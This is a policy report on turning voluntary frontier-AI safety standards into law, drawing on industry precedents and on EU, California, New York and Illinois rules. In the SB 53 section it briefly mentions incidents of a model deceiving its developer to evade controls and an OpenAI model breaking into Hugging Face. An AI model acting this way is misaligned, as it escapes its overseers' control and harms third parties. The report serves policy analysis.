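A legislature that insists on a finished test may therefore never get one. It could more usefully ask whether the testing body replaces its tests quickly enough, catches most planted faults each time, and admits when a result is inconclusive. The body's competence in these areas should outlast any one version of its tests.

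### Who should decide that it works?

Companies that would have to pass the test have a financial reason to call it unready. If compliance would cost a company $200 million a year, every three months of delay for further study saves it $50 million. The company can ask for more study in good faith, because the evidence will usually be ambiguous.

Companies also control much of that evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR extensive access but kept the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose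 that it had relied on redacted evidence. METR added that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure what to conclude from it.

Anthropic's reason may well be good, since helping rivals go faster could itself make AI more dangerous. But a legislator who has only the published version cannot check how METR drew its conclusions from the evidence. Whoever decides when a test becomes mandatory would need the right to see the full record, even if the public could not.

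A company whose models already pass the test may also have a reason to hurry, because it could gain if the test became law before smaller rivals were ready. Staff at the standards body might overrate a protocol they had designed, and under Hassabis's plan they would depend on the industry for most of their budget. Companies and staff should both give evidence, but someone who neither pays for compliance nor takes credit for the test should make the decision. A government agency fits that description better, although political pressure can delay it too.

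The burden of proof may matter as much as the choice of judge. If the standard stays voluntary until someone proves that it works, every unresolved doubt prolongs the voluntary phase. When the evidence is ambiguous, even an honest judge would then delay the mandatory phase as long as a company that wanted to delay it.

### How much could AI change during the trial?

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks double about every 3.6 months. If the trend continued, an 18-month trial would span five doublings, a 32-fold increase. The best public models had reached 27 hours, so they would reach 864 hours by the end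 of the trial, or about five months of full-time human work.

The result depends heavily on the rate. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 131 days for models released since 2023, and 196 days over the whole record. The table shows how many times longer the tasks would become at each rate.

| Doubling time | 6-month trial | 12-month trial | 18-month trial |
|---|---|---|---|
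| 3.6 months (November 2026 estimate) | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 131 days (since 2023, January 2026 estimate) | 2.6 | 6.9 | 18 |
| 196 days (whole record, January 2026 estimate) | 1.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 |

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for uncertainty in how long humans take to complete the tasks. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Over 18 months, a doubling time 10% longer would make the time horizon grow by a factor of about 23 instead of 32, and one 10% shorter by a factor of about 47. The horizons themselves were less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they were all too high or too low by the same proportion, the factor of 32 would not change.

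A 32-fold increase in task length does not mean that models become 32 times as capable or as dangerous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend may also apply to fewer kinds of task than it seems to. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train models on the result.

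Real work is often messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. For the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing. Legislators should therefore be wary of treating 864 hours as a forecast of what a model could do in an ordinary office or a terrorist's laboratory.

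The trend suggests that tests which are hard at the start of a trial may be too easy by the end. The trend also matters directly for dangers that depend on long stretches of unaided work, such as a cyberattack that a model runs from start to finish. Safeguards may improve over the same 18 months, so the overall risk could rise or fall. Good tests may be developed more slowly than capable models, because people still have to do much of the work of building them. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

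### How a first standard can become permanent

Waiting doesn't fully protect against a bad standard, because a voluntary standard can become entrenched before any law adopts it. Developers plan their releases around the tests, auditors train their staff to run them, and customers ask for the certificate. Companies that pass then have a reason to defend the tests. By the time legislators vote, those companies will organise against any law stricter than the existing standard, since a law that copies it will cost them almost nothing.

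Early legal choices also last. Ziosi and colleagues expect California's first decisions under SB 53 to shape how the state manages AI risks for years. Those decisions include which companies to cover, how much detail to require in safety frameworks, and how to sort incident reports. SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, so a weakness in California's approach could spread before anyone has seen how the approach works in practice. Some permanence is useful because companies are more likely to invest in a laboratory or a security system if they expect the requirement to last. Whether a standard can be corrected without losing that stability depends largely on who can amend it and how quickly.

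A further risk is that Congress could first displace state law on frontier AI, which lawyers call preemption, and leave the federal standard to a voluntary trial. The September accord cannot preempt state law, because it is not a law. If Congress did, large developers in California would lose their legal duty to follow their own frameworks, and no binding federal duty would replace it until the trial ended, if it ever did.

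Preempting state law first would also give companies less reason to support a federal rule. Suppose that complying with several state laws costs a company $80 million a year, and complying with a single federal law would cost $50 million. The company would save $30 million a year if the federal law replaced the state laws. If Congress had already preempted the state laws, the same federal law would add $50 million a year to the company's costs, and the company would have good reason to oppose it.

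Supporters of early preemption can reply that conflicting state rules waste money, and that companies may be reluctant to join a federal trial while dozens of states regulate the same models. These are reasons for Congress to replace state laws with a federal one, which it could do on the day the federal rule takes effect. Removing the state laws sooner would also leave legislators with less evidence, because Congress would be ending California's experiment just as it began its own trial to find out what works.

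## What happened when other industries made voluntary standards binding?

Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, airlines, carmakers and stockbrokers have tried to regulate themselves, and in each industry at least part of a voluntary standard later became compulsory. The change usually followed an accident or a missed target and usually took more than ten years. US defence contractors were due to move from checking their own cybersecurity to outside certification in November 2026, but the government suspended the move four months earlier.

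### Chemicals: a code without penalties

Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). The main cause was a few well-publicised accidents, above all the one at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Few people distinguished one chemical company from another, so careless companies damaged the reputations of careful ones. In October 1989 the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a code that every member had to adopt.

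The code listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution limits. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each chose its own target, and using less office paper could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for ignoring the code.

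King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution, using the emissions that US factories must report to the federal Toxics Release Inventory. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

Companies in the programme polluted more than comparable companies outside it, and after 1990 they improved more slowly relative to their sectors. The difference in improvement disappeared when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. The data provide no evidence that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

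Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, but this is weak evidence that the programme worked, because non-members cut their emissions faster after 1990 than before, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have led campaigners to concentrate on companies outside it.

The study measured only toxic emissions, while the code also covered areas such as emergency planning and worker safety. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. But the comparison was possible only because a law required every plant to report. King and Lenox thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries, and it still would be in AI.

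The association later tightened its rules. In 2002 one of its officials told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). These rules bound only members, but in 2006 Congress authorised federal security standards for high-risk chemical plants, whoever owned them. The standards took effect in 2007. Congress let the legal authority for them expire in July 2023, so a binding standard can also lapse.

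### Nuclear power: inspectors with a regulator behind them

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, US utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to do so, because another accident anywhere might have turned the public against every reactor in the country.

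All the utilities that ran nuclear plants joined INPO. Its teams, which include staff borrowed from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers who know its grade. The utilities' mutual insurer covers only INPO members and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

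INPO can also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. Joseph Rees, who wrote the main scholarly study of INPO, called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC then ordered the plant to shut down.

Plants became much more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. American reactors produced 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. Rees gives INPO much of the credit for making accidents less likely. But the NRC also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and both sets of changes reached every plant at about the same time, so there is no comparison group like the one for Responsible Care.

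Nuclear utilities also had less to lose by cooperating than AI developers do. Most were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so they could often recover safety costs from customers. A utility in Ohio did not lose business to one in Florida by spending an extra month on repairs.

One of INPO's standards did become law, after a lawsuit. INPO accredited plants' training programmes. In 1982 Congress told the NRC to issue regulations or other guidance on training, and the NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that endorsed the industry's accreditation and required nothing. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, and in 1990 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had wanted mandatory requirements. In 1993 the NRC required utilities to train staff by the systematic method INPO already used. Utilities could still use INPO's accreditation to show that they complied.

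Hassabis proposes a similar path for AI. But the training standard became binding because Congress had already passed a law and an outside group could go to court when the agency did too little, and his plan includes neither legislation nor a way for outsiders to sue.

### Aviation: a deadline that slipped

Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw eight lessons for AI from aviation and nuclear power. They argue that voluntary initiatives can be important because they apply companies' expertise and money to new risks. In both industries, though, companies already needed a government licence to operate. An airline that joins a voluntary safety scheme must still follow rules that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can enforce by grounding its planes.

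The safety management system shows how a voluntary practice became compulsory for airlines. It is a formal procedure for finding hazards, judging how serious they are, and checking that the remedies work, so it resembles an AI developer's safety framework. The path to a binding rule took eleven years:

1. In 2007 the FAA began a pilot project in which airlines could volunteer to build such a system.
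2. In February 2009 a commuter plane operated by Colgan Air crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people.
3. In August 2010 Congress ordered the FAA to require a safety management system of every scheduled airline, and gave it two years to issue the final rule.
4. The FAA issued the rule in January 2015, more than two years late.
5. Airlines had until March 2018 to comply.

The pilot project let the FAA and the airlines learn how the system worked in practice, and supporters of a voluntary phase for AI hope for a similar benefit. But more than seven of the eleven years came after Congress had decided the matter. An AI rule that took seven years to implement would come too late, because many generations of models would have been released by then.

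Aviation also has voluntary schemes that nobody has tried to make mandatory. In December 1974 a TWA flight descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report such near misses in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them. If the reports went straight to the agency that licenses pilots, many pilots would probably keep quiet. A mandatory AI regime might need a similar confidential channel for engineers, alongside compulsory reports from their employers.

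### European cars: a missed target, then a law

In 1998 the European carmakers' association, ACEA, promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of no more than 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008. That was a quarter below the 1995 average of about 186 grams. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made the same promise for 2009. The Commission said it would consider legislation if the industry missed its targets.

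The carmakers had promised to meet an average collectively but had not agreed how much each company would contribute. A company that sold heavy cars could therefore leave the effort to makers of small ones. This is the free-riding problem that weakens the threat of a law against a whole industry.

By 2004 the average had fallen only to 163 grams. The industry had taken nine years to get halfway to its target and had four years left. In February 2007 the Commission concluded that the voluntary approach would not meet the target and said it would propose a law. New cars sold in the EU in 2008 averaged about 154 grams, so the industry made roughly 70% of the cut it had promised.

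In 2009 the EU adopted a binding regulation that set an average of 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre for the whole market and gave each manufacturer its own target based on the weight of its cars. The Commission had wanted full compliance by 2012, but after carmakers and their governments lobbied, the law applied to 65% of each company's new cars in 2012 and to all of them only from 2015.

A manufacturer over its target paid a penalty for every car it sold: €5 for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each gram after that. A company that sold a million cars and missed its target by five grams would owe €235 million. By 2015 the average was 119.5 grams, well below the limit. Official emissions fell by about 2.5 grams a year between 1995 and 2008, and by almost 5 grams a year over the next seven years.

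Some of that improvement appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that cars on the road emitted about 9% more than their official figures in 2001 and about 40% more in 2015. The official average fell by 30% over those years, from about 170 grams to 119.5, but adding the gap back gives a drop of only 10%, from about 185 grams to 167. Manufacturers had become better at the test, for example by preparing test cars in ways that no owner would. AI developers could do the same with a compulsory benchmark. Fuel prices, car taxes and the recession of 2008 also affected which cars people bought, so the law did not cause all of the remaining drop.

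Even so, the voluntary phase was useful because everyone had agreed on a measure and a deadline, and nobody could seriously dispute it when the carmakers fell behind. The Commission acted almost two years before the deadline, using figures that governments had collected.

### Stockbrokers: from optional membership to FINRA

FINRA, the model for both Hassabis's standards body and the labs' Standards Authority, grew out of a voluntary effort by US securities dealers. The dealers had written a code of fair practice under the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal law that the Supreme Court struck down in 1935. They kept a voluntary association going, but it failed because it had no effective way to discipline anyone.

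In 1938 Congress passed the Maloney Act, which let associations of securities dealers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and punish members who broke their rules. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered in 1939. Firms could still stay out, but the act let members deny them the discounts that dealers gave one another, which made it hard for outsiders to sell new share issues. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for almost every firm that deals with the public. The association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange in 2007 to become FINRA.

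FINRA can fine a broker or expel it from the industry. The SEC, in turn, has extensive powers over FINRA. It can:

- approve or reject most changes to FINRA's rules
- add to the rules or delete from them on its own initiative
- reduce or cancel a penalty that FINRA has imposed on a broker
- censure FINRA, restrict its activities, remove its directors or revoke its registration.

In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, published evidence that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding certain price quotations, which kept their profit on each trade high. The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated and in 1996 censured the dealers' association for failing to police its members. The association agreed to spend $100 million over five years on better enforcement. It had missed or tolerated the practice, and outsiders found it because the prices were public.

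A body for AI would have a harder job than FINRA. Brokers carry out huge numbers of similar transactions, so their regulator can learn from many small violations and order refunds. Frontier developers release a few models a year, and the worst accidents might be irreversible. The proposed Standards Authority resembles the powerless association of the mid-1930s more than it resembles FINRA, because no law backs it.

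### Defence contractors: the pause in outside certification

US defence contractors have had binding cybersecurity rules for years, but for most of that time they judged their own compliance. Since 2016, the Department of Defense has required contractors that hold sensitive unclassified information to apply 110 security measures, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO. A later reform changed who checks compliance. This makes the case a useful comparison for California's SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its framework but doesn't require an outsider to verify that it does.

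Self-assessment worked badly. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that contractors did not consistently apply the required measures. According to the Department of Justice, a contractor called MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142. It had only 22% of the required controls in place, according to the law firm Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program*. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, and later paid $4.6 million to settle the government's fraud claims.

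In 2020 the US Department of Defense launched the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to make companies prove their security before winning contracts. It now has three levels. Companies with the least sensitive information assess themselves every year. Most companies with sensitive defense information need a certificate from a private assessor every three years, and government assessors inspect those with the most critical information.

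Small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of defence contractors, objected to the cost. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. It simplified the programme in 2021. Implementation then stayed largely on hold until late 2024 while officials finished the regulations, according to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review*. The first phase, which requires only self-assessment, began on 10 November 2025. Private certification was to start exactly a year later.

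On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended that second phase. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, also said there were too few assessors to do the work by November, according to the department's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* (2026).

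GAO had warned about this in March, when it found that the department had not documented how it would cope if private assessors could not meet demand. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*, Host (2026) reported that there were around 100 assessors and quoted experts who thought the programme needed thousands. The department had estimated in its 2024 rule that about 76,600 companies would need a private certificate. Each certificate lasts three years, so this would require roughly 25,500 assessments a year, or about five a week for each of 100 assessors. The DoD Inspector General (2025) also found that the department had no process for verifying that the accreditation body authorised only assessors who met the requirements.

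The department received more than 1,100 responses when it asked companies for their views, and over half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). But the responses do not all support the department's explanation. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, citing Federal News Network, says internal summaries of 997 responses frequently mentioned the cost of software, specialised systems and paperwork. Some also complained about the price of assessments. The government had already required much of that security for years, so the pause would save a company that had complied only the assessor's fee, while other contractors would avoid the security costs only by going without the required security.

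In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026), Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer at the department, argued against loosening the standard, but Davies wants a more dynamic programme that relies less on assessments at a single point in time. That criticism applies even more strongly to AI, since a developer may change a model or its safeguards several times between annual audits.

A survey by CyberSheath suggests that US defense contractors have become less sure of their own assessments. The average CMMC score rose from +33 in 2025 to +51 in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). Yet the share of contractors with high confidence in their self-assessed readiness fell from 89% to 65%, and only 1% said they were fully ready for a CMMC assessment (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). The prospect of an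 outside inspection may have made contractors judge themselves more honestly, but CyberSheath sells them compliance services and so has a commercial interest in finding them unprepared.

The department's task force had 60 days to report. By 27 October it had outlined several short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Hive Systems lists a narrower restart of the second phase among the options, but the department had not approved any of them or set a new date. In the meantime, contractors assess themselves, and the government checks some of them.

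Officials suspended CMMC even though it had a detailed standard, an act of Congress behind it and a published start date. They could do so without asking Congress because the department controlled the schedule. The department had also set the date before it had the assessors it needed. Certifying six AI companies would take far fewer assessors, but they would need much rarer skills.

### What recurs, and how much it proves

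The table shows how long each change took. For chemicals and nuclear power, it covers only the part of the voluntary programme that became law.

| Standard | Voluntary or self-assessed from | Binding or externally checked from | Years | What prompted the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of chemical plants | 2002 | 2007, expired in 2023 | 5 | Fear of terrorism |
| Airline safety management systems | 2007 | 2018 | 11 | A fatal crash |
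| Carbon dioxide from new European cars | 1998 | 2012 | 14 | Carmakers falling behind their target |
| Training of nuclear plant staff | 1979 | 1993 | 14 | An accident, then a lawsuit |
| Conduct of US stockbrokers | 1939 | 1983 | 44 | The SEC's wish to stop supervising non-members itself |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 2016 | Planned for 2026, suspended | – | Poor results from self-assessment |

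Making voluntary standards binding worked best where a government body could already punish companies. The NRC could close a reactor, the FAA could ground an airline, and the SEC could discipline both brokers and their association. American officials have no comparable general power over frontier AI models, though they have used export controls as an improvised substitute.

Outsiders also had data that the companies did not control. European governments recorded the emissions of every new car, and anyone could study share prices on Nasdaq. The Toxics Release Inventory provided similar data on Responsible Care's members, but nobody used the data to punish them, and they improved no faster than their competitors. Information seems to have helped most when someone had the power to act on it.

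Individual responsibility also mattered, at least for cars. Manufacturers missed a shared target but beat one that the law divided among them. The September 2026 accord improves on the carmakers' pledge by giving each AI company its own commitments, but it doesn't set a numerical target for any of them.

None of this proves that these features caused the success, because writers on AI policy tend to pick industries that became safer. Simpson and colleagues, for example, say they chose two in which industry consortia had been key to better safety. Suppose that 80 of 100 voluntary schemes had a strong regulator, and that eight of those 80 and two of the other 20 became effective binding rules. The success rate is 10% in both groups, so the regulator made no difference. But someone who studied only the ten successes would find that eight had a strong regulator, and could mistake that for evidence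 that strong regulators help.

A better test would start from a list of voluntary schemes drawn up before their outcomes were known, including those that companies quietly abandoned. King and Lenox came closest to this, but they compared companies within one scheme. We also can't observe how nuclear power would have developed without the NRC. The cases are more useful for showing what can go wrong, such as an agency missing a deadline by years, companies learning to beat a test, or a certification scheme having too few certifiers.

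## What happened when governments planned to make AI standards binding?

The European Union and three American states now legally require some of the safety practices that developers had adopted voluntarily. Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom announced similar plans, but these stalled. The state laws mainly require companies to write safety documents, follow them and report serious incidents. Only the EU lets a regulator restrict or withdraw a model because of the risk it poses.

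### The European Union set the date before it had a code

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, before anyone had written the Code of Practice that would tell developers of general-purpose models how to comply. The Act set a timetable:

- By 2 May 2025, the Code should be ready.
- From 2 August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have binding duties.
- From 2 August 2026, the European Commission can enforce those duties and impose fines.
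- By 2 August 2027, models that were already on the market before August 2025 must comply too.

The drafters finished the Code on 10 July 2025, almost ten weeks late, but the duties still began on 2 August. If no adequate code had been ready by then, the Act would have let the Commission write common rules itself. Companies therefore had much less reason to delay the Code than they would have to delay standards under Hassabis's plan.

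All developers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the businesses that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. That threshold is a tenth of California's, and the Act sets no minimum revenue. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

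The Act had already passed and its date was fixed, so a company could no longer hope to avoid a law by making voluntary promises. A developer that refused to sign the Code would still have to meet every duty in the Act, and would have to show the Commission in some other way that it did.

Signing the Code also had advantages. The Commission said it would supervise signatories mainly by checking whether they followed the Code, and warned that other companies might receive more requests for information. It may also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. For the first year, it promised to treat signatories that had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith, which in effect made that year a voluntary trial with a known end date.

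About two dozen companies had signed the Code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In September 2026, Meta signed President Trump's accord, which carries no penalty. Meta is only one company, but its choices fit the theory that companies sign more readily when a promise has no legal weight.

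The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the process. It can also skip them if it searches properly, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and finds nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. This second exception could become important, since the Pentagon's certification scheme ran short of assessors for a much easier job.

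These evaluators examine the model, while the developer itself reviews whether it has followed its safety framework and whether the framework is still good enough. The Code doesn't require an independent review of either question.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. If the Commission caught one violation in twenty and imposed the maximum fine each time, each violation would cost that developer €30 million on average. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so a dangerous one could reach the public before officials had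 examined it.

### California made companies' own frameworks enforceable

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on 29 September 2024. SB 1047 contained bans on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, according to Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026). Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn years of voluntary corporate commitments into accountability that the public can monitor and the state can enforce.

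Legislators also weakened SB 53 before it passed. A July version would have required annual third-party checks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the final law does not. A further analysis by the committee lists other concessions: the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, some kinds of incident now count only if they cause harm, and contractors lost their whistleblower protection. The attorney general also lost the power to update the law's definitions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes each year, which will take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

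The duties depend on the size of the company. Any developer above the computing threshold must:

- publish a short report with each new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them
- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let its safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation.

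A large developer, with revenue above $500 million, must also follow its own published framework and review it every year. With each model, it must say how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing the risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models. It may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

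In the text that AGORA reproduces, the civil penalty applies only to large developers. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without risking that fine, so its reporting duty is barely mandatory by the test used here. The maximum fine of $1 million is modest for a large developer, since it would be 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue.

A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. There are four kinds of incident:

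- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

These definitions failed their first serious test when the law did not cover the OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, called the omission a mistake. Under the first and third definitions, a break-in that injures nobody does not count, even if it clearly shows that a developer's controls have failed. The law therefore leaves out the near misses that legislators could learn most from.

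SB 53 also contains a small mechanism for making federal standards binding, though it covers only incident reporting. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow the federal standards, but it violates California law if it fails to meet them. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become enforceable in California against any large developer that opts in. The mechanism does not apply to safety frameworks.

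### How much does "trust but verify" verify?

Newsom's expert group set out the principle behind SB 53, "trust but verify", in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under this principle, companies design their own safety practices and others check the evidence. The group also warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" because companies can distort what the public understands, as tobacco companies did.

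SB 53 does more to promote trust than to verify that developers keep their commitments. A developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but it need not use any particular assessor or give one access. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but SB 53 does not entitle it to inspect the company or demand the full assessments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without robust outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. If a company's framework promised ten hours of expert testing for a certain danger and the company did two, the attorney general would probably find out only if an employee came forward.

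The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi and twelve co-authors published in November 2026, identifies three areas where California has more to do.

**Outside assessment** is the first. California needs to strengthen the organisations and methods it would rely on to evaluate models, because a law requiring verification would need people able to do it.

**Incident reporting** needs to give the government enough information about serious events. The OpenAI break-in shows how much the present definitions can miss.

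**Automated AI research** is the newest problem. If AI did all the work of developing better AI, progress could accelerate sharply inside a company before the company released anything. SB 53 covers internal use but relies on quarterly summaries. At the doubling time METR estimated in November, the length of task that models can complete grows about 1.8-fold in three months. A summary could be badly out of date by the time officials read it, and much more so if AI were speeding up the research.

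Carnegie's report is a guide to implementing SB 53, written by people who broadly support the law. One now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, although both finished their work on the report before taking those jobs. Stanford Law School was more critical, concluding that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions", whereas safety requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance.

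The first official evidence is due soon. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must publish a similar one on whistleblower reports. A nearly empty incident report could mean that developers had a safe year, or equally that the definitions left out most of what went wrong.

### New York removed its audit duty and Illinois added one

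In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which was stricter than California's law. It would have required an annual independent audit and banned large developers from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to amend it. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the March 2026 amendments removed the audit, the ban, and a section protecting whistleblowers. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one. Most of the rest of the act now follows California's SB 53.

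New York kept one important advantage over California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services that will run the scheme and can make rules. Its rules could include extra reporting requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. The office can therefore fix some gaps without waiting for the legislature. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers will pay the office's running costs, and from 2028 the office must report every year on any changes the law needs.

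Illinois went further than either, becoming the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its legislators had left SB 315 idle for more than a year, then amended and passed it within three weeks in May 2026. The vote was 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

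The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The duty to have a safety framework also begins in 2028. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. But the Act sets no deadline for completing the report after the auditor is hired, so the first one could appear well after January 2028.

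The auditors will check whether a company complies with the Act, which requires the company to follow its own framework. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audits as a check on companies' compliance with "their own standards". A company with lenient thresholds could therefore pass every year. The auditors would still catch a company that promised ten hours of testing and did two, whereas California would probably miss it.

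| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework duty from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | Removed before the law took effect | Every year from 2028 |
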